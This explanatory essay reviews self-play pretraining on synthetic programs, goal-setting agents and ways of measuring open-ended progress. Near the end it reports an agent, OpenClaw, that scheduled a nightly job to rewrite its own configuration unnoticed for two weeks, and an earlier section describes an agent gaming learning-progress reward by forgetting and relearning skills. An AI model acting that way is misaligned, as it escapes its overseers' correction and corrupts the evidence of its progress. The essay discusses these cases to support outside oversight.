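| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The full method beat the fixed distribution on every kind of natural data. The DNA file uses only eight symbols, the four bases in upper and lower case, and knowing this is enough to reduce the bits needed per symbol from 8 to 3. The learner trained on the fixed distribution reached about 3 bits, while the full method's learner also found some of the patterns within the DNA.

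However, the variant with shuffled rewards achieved 74% of the full method's improvement on text and 83% on source code, though only 37% on images. Its distribution changed from round to round but did not follow the learner's progress. The archive of varied programs and the replay of old ones probably explain much of its success. Following the learner clearly helped, but by less than the comparison with the fixed distribution alone suggests.

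More computing power lowered the loss further, along curves of the form

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches. The exponent b is 0.123 for text, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. For most kinds of data, self-play's exponents are similar to the published ones or somewhat higher. This comparison leaves out the floor, which should be higher for a learner that never sees natural data. Such a learner can improve at the same rate as an ordinary model and still never predict English well.

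The fixed distribution also improved much more slowly in this larger comparison, for which the researchers tuned its settings separately. In theory it should be enough, since it gives every program some chance of appearing. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that small imperfections in the learner can undermine this. Let w be the probability that the training distribution gives to the process behind some data, and let η be the number of bits by which the learner's average training loss exceeds the minimum. The learner's total squared prediction error on that process is then at most about

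1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

If w is one in a million, a perfect learner's total error is at most about 22, however long the sequence. With an η of 0.01 bits, the limit rises to about 11,000. For infinitely many processes, a badly placed imperfection does cause an error of this order, although it has little effect on average over the training distribution. A generator that makes useful programs 1,000 times more common makes the second term 1,000 times smaller for them. Because this is a worst-case result, it offers only a possible explanation of the fixed distribution's poor performance.

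Cowsik and colleagues also compared self-play with data from random grammars, which are sets of rules that build strings out of nested parts. They used a new grammar for every 4,095 bytes. Learners trained on this data did better than learners trained by self-play on text and code, which have a similar nested structure, but worse on images, music and speech. A fixed distribution can therefore beat an adaptive one if its designers know what kind of data the learner will be tested on.

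### What the generator found and the learner could do

The generator found programs that print well-known kinds of mathematical sequences. Among 164 million programs from the fixed distribution, 1,526 printed arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7. None printed a geometric, quadratic, cubic or Fibonacci-like sequence, which implies that each of these kinds would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to appear. In self-play, all four had appeared by round 512. An arithmetic sequence appeared in round 0, but the generator had not yet learned anything, so this is not evidence about the effect of self-play.

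To check whether the generator's programs became more useful over a run, the researchers collected 4.19 million from different stages and trained new learners on these fixed collections. Collections that extended to later stages contained more learnable structure, as measured by epiplexity, and led to better predictions on text, audio and images. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the programs the search finds, and a learner can get it even when the mixture no longer adapts.

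The learner could also pick up a new task from examples in its input, without further training. In one task, it saw pairs of numbers followed by their sum, which wraps round at 256, so 200 and 100 give 44. After about four examples, it added the lower four binary digits correctly, and after eight, the upper four too. With enough examples, it was almost always right at reversing strings, looking up pairs in a list, and tracking a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. The learners trained on random grammars did well only at looking up pairs, and those trained on the fixed distribution showed little of this ability.

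### Universal structure and contingent information

Cowsik and colleagues explain these results by dividing what a model learns into two parts. *Universal structure* consists of patterns that many processes share, such as copying, repetition and nesting. *Contingent information* consists of facts about a particular world or data set, such as the spelling of English words. Computation can generate the former, but the latter has to come from the world. They express this as

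L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. During self-play, D_c stays fixed while D_u grows, so the loss falls toward a floor that only natural data can lower.

The score on text illustrates the division. A predictor that used only English character frequencies would need fewer than 5 bits per byte, while the million-parameter learner needed 5.34. These frequencies are contingent facts about English, so a learner can't discover them by practising on invented programs, but it can learn to count characters as it reads. Bloem (2025) points out in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* that a character's share of the start of a string is usually a reasonable guide to its share of the end, whatever the string is about. Bloem trained models on random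 strings that had passed through randomly initialised neural networks. After training on this fixed source, the models also predicted real data better than chance, and larger models did better.

The division makes sense, and it matches the earlier distinction between what a closed training loop can compute and what it must get from outside. The formula is weaker evidence. It predicts a power law only because Cowsik and colleagues assume that self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate. They cautiously suggest that the similar exponents mean universal structure is an important part of what models learn in ordinary pretraining. DNA fits this poorly, with an exponent of 0.435 in self-play and 0.01 to 0.06 in published work. The self-play learner was probably still making easy gains, such as learning that only eight symbols occur, which a model trained on DNA would make almost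 immediately.

### Whether self-play saves natural data

Self-play could still be useful as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with a 24.4-million-parameter model. With the warm-up, the model needed 320 million bytes of audio training data instead of 496 million, and 421 million bytes of image data instead of 588 million. The difference in loss was much smaller at the end of training than at the start.

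These savings exclude the resources used for self-play, on the grounds that many later runs can share one warm-up. If the warm-up used the full budget of 34 billion bytes, about 200 runs would have to share it for their combined savings to match the training data it used, even without counting the generator's training.

Studies of larger models have reached different conclusions about whether such warm-ups help. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, tested fixed synthetic sources, including nested brackets and cellular automata. When they counted the warm-up as part of the total computation, models given a warm-up never predicted text better than models trained only on natural text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens (word fragments) many times. They also reproduced an earlier gain of 5.4% from cellular automata, but it disappeared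 when they chose better starting values for the model's parameters. When they didn't count the warm-up's computation, it helped with 100 million tokens of natural text but not with a billion.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report more positive results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. A short warm-up on brackets reduced the natural text a three-billion-parameter model needed by at least 21 billion tokens, and a seven-billion-parameter model still benefited. They did not vary the starting values, and they measured scores on ten benchmarks, whereas Stern and colleagues mainly measured how well models predicted text. The helpful warm-ups were those that improved a model's ability to retrieve something from much earlier in its input, a skill the self-play learner also acquired.

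Neither group tested a source that adapts to the learner. The self-play experiments stop below 25 million parameters, so nobody knows whether an adaptive generator would keep its advantage at practical model sizes. Cowsik and colleagues think larger models may need a more expressive programming language.

### How natural data influenced the experiment

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* uses no natural data in its training steps, but natural data influenced the experiment in other ways. Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by their average loss on web text and DNA, because there is no obvious way to choose them using a purely synthetic objective. They also compared rewards mostly on natural data. They took the ten extra instructions from patterns common in programs written by people, but these instructions don't explain self-play's lead, because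 the fixed distribution had them too.

Such choices pass on little information. Picking the best of 1,000 settings conveys at most 10 bits, far too few to contain an English vocabulary. These choices can still greatly affect performance, since a bad learning rate can ruin a run. The experiment does not show how well self-play would do if its designers had to choose every setting without looking at natural data.

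*PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026) uses natural data much more directly. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates practice data, and the system keeps a new version only if training on its output helps a small network learn a chosen natural data set. On four language and code data sets, the resulting programs let networks match a hand-designed curriculum with 9% to 33% fewer training steps on the natural data. Gu and colleagues call the self-play method unsupervised, which is true of each run but not of the choice between settings.

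People also chose how to measure progress in self-play. The learner's own loss cannot measure it, because the generator keeps changing the programs, and a rising loss may only mean that they have become harder. Cowsik and colleagues instead tested learners on fixed natural data sets that the generator could not change. For each data set, their curves include only the combinations of model size, training time and number of models that did better than every combination that used less compute. The curves therefore cannot rise. If further training made a learner worse at predicting speech, the speech curve would omit those later results.

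## Whether progress toward self-chosen goals is improvement

Cowsik and colleagues' learner always had the same goal, predicting the next byte. A learner that also chooses its own goals is harder to assess, because it can choose goals it has already met.

### A goal that any behaviour achieves

Suppose a robot arm swings at random and knocks a cup off a table. If it then adopts "put the cup on the floor" as its goal, it has succeeded. Had it missed, "leave the cup alone" would have worked equally well. In general, let b_t be a learner's behaviour at time t, and let its goal at that time be to behave in exactly that way:

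R_t(b) = 1 if b = b_t, and 0 otherwise

If a learner may pick its goal after the fact, any change in its behaviour counts as success. This is the *triviality problem*. A learner that always picks whatever it just did as its goal has a score, R_t(b_t), of 1 whether training helps, harms or does nothing. Its list of achieved goals also keeps growing as long as its behaviour keeps changing.

Success at a self-chosen goal is evidence of improvement only if something restricts the choice of goal. Otherwise, either of two different behaviours can count as better, depending on the goal chosen. Requiring the learner to announce its goal in advance doesn't solve this, because a robot arm could announce that it will stay still and then do so.

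### How agents set goals for themselves

In practice, designers restrict the choice heavily. Researchers use the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, and R_g is a function that measures progress toward it. For a robot that moves blocks, z_g might be a target position, and R_g might return 1 when the block is within a centimetre of it. The description can also be an image, a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", or a set of weights on several objectives. The agent observes its situation, picks a goal, acts, computes its own reward with R_g and learns from the result. The simplest autotelic agents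 choose only from goals a designer has supplied, while more advanced ones also learn the descriptions and reward functions.

Whether an agent picks its own goals can depend on what counts as part of the agent. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, a program that chooses at the start of each training episode how to balance outside rewards against rewards for exploring. Its developers treated this choice as a way of adjusting the reward. If the mechanism that makes the choice counts as part of the agent, Agent57 is autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals, but classifying it this way doesn't improve its performance.

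Many of these agents choose goals by learning progress, much as Matiisen and colleagues' teacher program chose sums. As *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) explains, the agent compares its performance d on each goal at two times:

LP(g) = |d(g, now) − d(g, earlier)|

A robot might have these success rates:

| Goal | Earlier | Now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the block | 98% | 99% | 1 |
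| Lift the block | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| Stack two blocks | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| Lift the table | 0% | 0% | 0 |

If the robot picks goals in proportion to learning progress, it spends 61% of its attempts on lifting the block, 37% on stacking, 2% on touching and none on the table. Stacking gets so much practice because the robot is forgetting how to do it, and the measure counts a decline in skill as progress. An agent rewarded for total learning progress could exploit this by letting a skill fall from 80% to 40%, relearning it and repeating the cycle forever, with a reward of 40 for each fall and each recovery.

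Tracking progress on each goal separately is impractical when there are very many goals. The language-model agent in *MAGELLAN* (2025) instead predicts its learning progress using similarities in meaning between goals, and it mastered every goal in a large space. This result is informative because the agent could not remove goals that were too hard for it.

Picking goals after the fact can help an agent learn, even though it is useless for measuring how well the agent performs. In *hindsight relabelling*, an agent that misses its goal treats the state it reached as if that had been the goal, and so learns how to get there. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). Their agent flipped switches one at a time to match a random target pattern, with no credit for a partial match. Forty switches have about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips them at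 random almost never succeeds. An ordinary learner solved the puzzle with up to 13 switches, while one that used relabelling solved it with up to 50. The researchers scored both learners on the original targets.

### A fixed measure set from outside

The simplest remedy is for someone else to set a fixed test before the learner starts. Scores on the same test are comparable, and the learner cannot raise its score by redefining success. The 4,096 multiplications were such a test for the arithmetic program.

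However, a fixed test measures only what its author included. If the arithmetic program had also learned long division, its exam score would not have shown it. Colas and colleagues point out that an autotelic agent may develop more behaviours than an experimenter can list. They would rather have people interact with the agent and look for what it does well, since a capable agent can do badly on a test of skills it never learned.

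Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman go further, arguing that fixed objectives can block discovery. In Hughes and colleagues' summary of Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book, the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so a search that always moves toward it gets stuck. Stanley and Lehman recommend searching instead for whatever is new and interesting. POET's kneeling walker, which learned to stand on a harder course, fits this argument.

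They had already tested the idea in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends came close to the exit. Breeding from the robots that finished nearest the exit produced one that solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 when they bred from robots that finished somewhere new.

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment is strong evidence against always using the goal to guide a search, but not against using it to judge the result. They could count 39 successes only because the exit stayed in the same place. The maze also suits a search for novelty, because a finishing position is only two numbers and the number of places to finish is limited. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as broad as mathematics, an open-ended system may end up pursuing obscure theorems. Someone then has to decide which discoveries are interesting. Designers increasingly give this job to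 language models, although *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that the models choose goals differently from people.

### An observer who keeps learning

Hughes and colleagues propose a definition that does not require a list of tasks. A system produces a series of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be scientific papers or successive versions of a Go program. After seeing the first t artifacts, an observer predicts a later one, X_T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. The system is *novel* if

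for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and *learnable* if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning will always encounter something harder to predict later. The second means that seeing more of the series always improves the observer's predictions. A system that satisfies both conditions is *open-ended* for that observer.

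A television showing random static is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned its statistics, later static is no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the system is novel but not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo's successive versions as open-ended for expert players, who can learn from its games and still find later versions surprising.

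This definition is attractive because it can cover discoveries that nobody thought to test for. Fixing the error measure in advance also prevents a trivial solution, in which an observer ignores the real artifacts and invents a series that meets both conditions.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long they observe it. An observer who already knew the perfect strategy for Go, and tracked AlphaZero's results against that strategy, would find no version novel. An average player would eventually stop learning from AlphaZero because its style becomes too strange. AdA's novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that period.

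A more serious objection is that a system can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. Suppose a program keeps a running total and adds or subtracts 1 in each round, depending on a coin toss. The best prediction of any future total is the current one, and its expected squared error is

E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

At round 100 of the coin-tossing program, the expected error is 100 for a prediction about round 200 and 200 for one about round 300. By round 150, the expected error for round 200 has fallen to 50. The program is open-ended because predictions get worse further into the future and better with more history. A learner whose parameters drifted at random would also qualify. Restricting the predictions to something valuable, such as playing strength, would not solve this, because the error can grow whether strength is rising or falling.

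The example shows that we can't conclude a system is improving just because it meets Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. This doesn't refute their argument, which is that superhuman AI must be open-ended, not that every open-ended system is improving.

They also ask whether a system can be its own observer, and find that the definition doesn't rule this out. When a system uses its own judgements to improve itself, they call it a *proxy observer*. Their examples are AlphaGo, which plays against its own policy and learns from the surprises its search finds, and a person who has a series of insights, each building on the last. But KataGo also observed itself in this way, with the rules of Go determining the winner, and never discovered its weakness with rings. So a system can learn a great deal by observing itself, but outsiders need other evidence that it has improved.

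### A growing repertoire

PowerPlay measures progress by what the learner can solve. One version of a learner is better than another if it solves everything the other does and at least one more task. Take three versions of an arithmetic program:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Addition, subtraction |
| 2 | Addition, subtraction, multiplication |
| 3 | Addition, multiplication, division, square roots |

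Version 2 is better than version 1. Version 3 solves the most tasks but can no longer subtract, so this rule cannot rank it against either.

People can apply the rule without agreeing on how much each task matters. If no task has a negative weight, a repertoire that contains another scores at least as high whatever the weights are. If neither repertoire contains the other, the ranking depends on the weights. For example, version 3 beats version 2 by 4 points to 3 when every task is worth one point, but version 2 wins by 5 to 4 when subtraction is worth three points and every other task is worth one.

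Comparable pairs become rare as the number of tasks grows. If two learners each solve any given task with probability one half, independently, the chance that one repertoire contains the other is

2 · (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ

This is 11% for ten tasks and 0.6% for 20. Real abilities overlap more than this, since most programs that can multiply can also add. But *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007), a thesis on artificial evolution, describes the same difficulty with competing players. One player dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. In some experiments by Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack, more than 75% of the players the search had explored were undominated.

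The main objection is that a longer list may not be a better one. The rule assumes that no task has a negative value, but PowerPlay's "2, 2 → 5" has a negative value for anyone who wants correct sums.

### Tasks the learner did not choose

Another test is whether self-directed practice helps an agent with tasks that people set. Colas and colleagues suggest treating the self-directed phase as preparation, then measuring how well and how quickly the agent learns the new tasks compared with agents trained only on those tasks. Because the agent cannot choose tasks that suit it, success shows that its skills are useful beyond the goals it set itself.

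Cloos and colleagues compared their island agents with inexperienced ones, so their result shows that the experience was useful, but not that choosing freely was better than following a curriculum for the same 30 hours. The agents' freedom was also limited. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) observes that an agent's implementation or system prompt always constrains the goals it sets, even when the prompt is just a vague instruction to be creative.

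The usual objection is that people pick the transfer tasks, so the test favours whatever they consider relevant. Colas and colleagues add that performance on later tasks is only a proxy, since children at play are not preparing for any particular task. They also note that evolution shaped this kind of play by selecting for reproductive success. That weakens the objection, because reproductive success is an outside measure that no child chose.

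Despite these limits, transfer is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence if the experimenter chooses the tasks in advance and gives a control group the same amount of practice. A failure to transfer is harder to interpret than a success, because the learner may have acquired skills that the chosen tasks do not require.

### Progress against past, present and unseen opponents

Researchers who evolve competing populations have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. When predators and prey improve at the same rate, the predators catch no more prey than before. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. Researchers therefore cannot tell from scores against current opponents whether either side is improving.

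In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed a test that would be impossible in nature. They had the best player of each generation compete against the best opponents of every earlier generation, and plotted the results as a grid of shaded squares. In theory, steady progress produces smooth shading, because later players beat older opponents by larger margins, while regular cycling produces diagonal bands.

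Real grids are often harder to read. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten were irregular patchworks that resembled tartan. None had regular bands. They then evolved players of rock-paper-scissors. With a simple genetic code, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations and produced the predicted bands. But irregular cycles and random drift could both produce tartan, so a reader could not tell them apart from the grid alone.

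Miconi separates three meanings of progress that earlier researchers had often confused. *Local* progress means new players do better than their ancestors against current opponents, *historical* progress means they do better against all opponents met so far, and *global* progress means they do better against all possible opponents. The rock-paper-scissors learner that always beats its previous version can keep making local progress forever without making any global progress.

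Training against an archive of past champions encourages learners to get better at beating their ancestors (historical progress), but does not guarantee that they get better against opponents in general (global progress). In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon discuss an experiment by Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano in which robots trained against an archive beat their own ancestors more reliably, but in some conditions lost to robots trained without one. Miconi and Channon conclude that tests within a single run cannot establish general superiority, so they also match players from separate runs.

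Ficici proved that the gap between historical and global progress depends on what "better" means. If it means a higher average score against all opponents, a new champion can outperform the old one against every opponent met so far and still be worse overall. If the goal is a Nash equilibrium, historical progress guarantees global progress as long as the search never discards information, which quickly becomes impractical.

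*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares four methods of training simulated wheeled robots as predators and prey, with ten runs per method. A predator scores between 0 and 1, with a higher score for a faster catch, and the prey gets 1 minus that score. The table shows the average score of each method's champions against the 40 opposing champions, most of which came from other runs.

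| Training method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Archive that drops weaker opponents | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| "Generalist" method | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The generalist method trains robots against some opponents and then tests them against the full set, including ones they have not trained against. A changed robot replaces an old one only if it does better on this wider test. All four methods produced global progress in the long run, but only the generalist method did so at every stage, while the others sometimes went backwards. The generalist method's robots still had weaknesses. One generally effective predator spun harmlessly on the spot whenever a particular prey moved back and forth.

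Only global progress supports the claim that a learner has improved in general. Nobody can test a learner against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress using opponents from separate training runs. An attacker trained specifically to beat the learner may still find a weakness, as happened with KataGo. Historical progress supports the narrower claim that the learner has become better at handling the challenges it faced earlier.

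The same distinction applies to learners that choose goals instead of opponents. Rising success on a current goal is local progress, and PowerPlay's growing list of solved tasks is historical progress. Held-out tasks can estimate global progress only if the scoring scale stays fixed. For this reason, XLand's evaluation did not rely on normalised scores that changed as stronger agents appeared.

### Who can correct the feedback

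In Schaul's closed system, an outside observer may see that the learner is getting worse but cannot correct its internal feedback if that feedback drifts from what the observer wants. Asking people for their preferences would keep the feedback accurate but open the system. A reward model trained on stored preferences keeps the system closed, but the agent may learn to exploit it, and the model becomes less reliable as the agent's outputs move away from the stored examples.

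Checking an open-ended system once before it starts is not enough. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such a system can pass a safety check and later produce something the check did not cover. They cite a report about OpenClaw, an AI agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

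For outside correction to work, people need access to the feedback, and the learner must not be able to block or rewrite their changes. Schaul expects that anyone who builds superhuman AI will want to keep checking it instead of trusting a closed system to keep behaving as intended. He thinks bad behaviour may be much easier to detect afterwards than to prevent by design. Relying on later detection is reasonable while a learner is confined to a simulator, but outside it some damage cannot be undone.

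Correction also requires people to understand what the learner produces. Hughes and colleagues note that if its artifacts become too complex for human observers, people can no longer give informed guidance. By their definition, the learner would also stop being open-ended for those observers, even if it kept making discoveries by its own standards.
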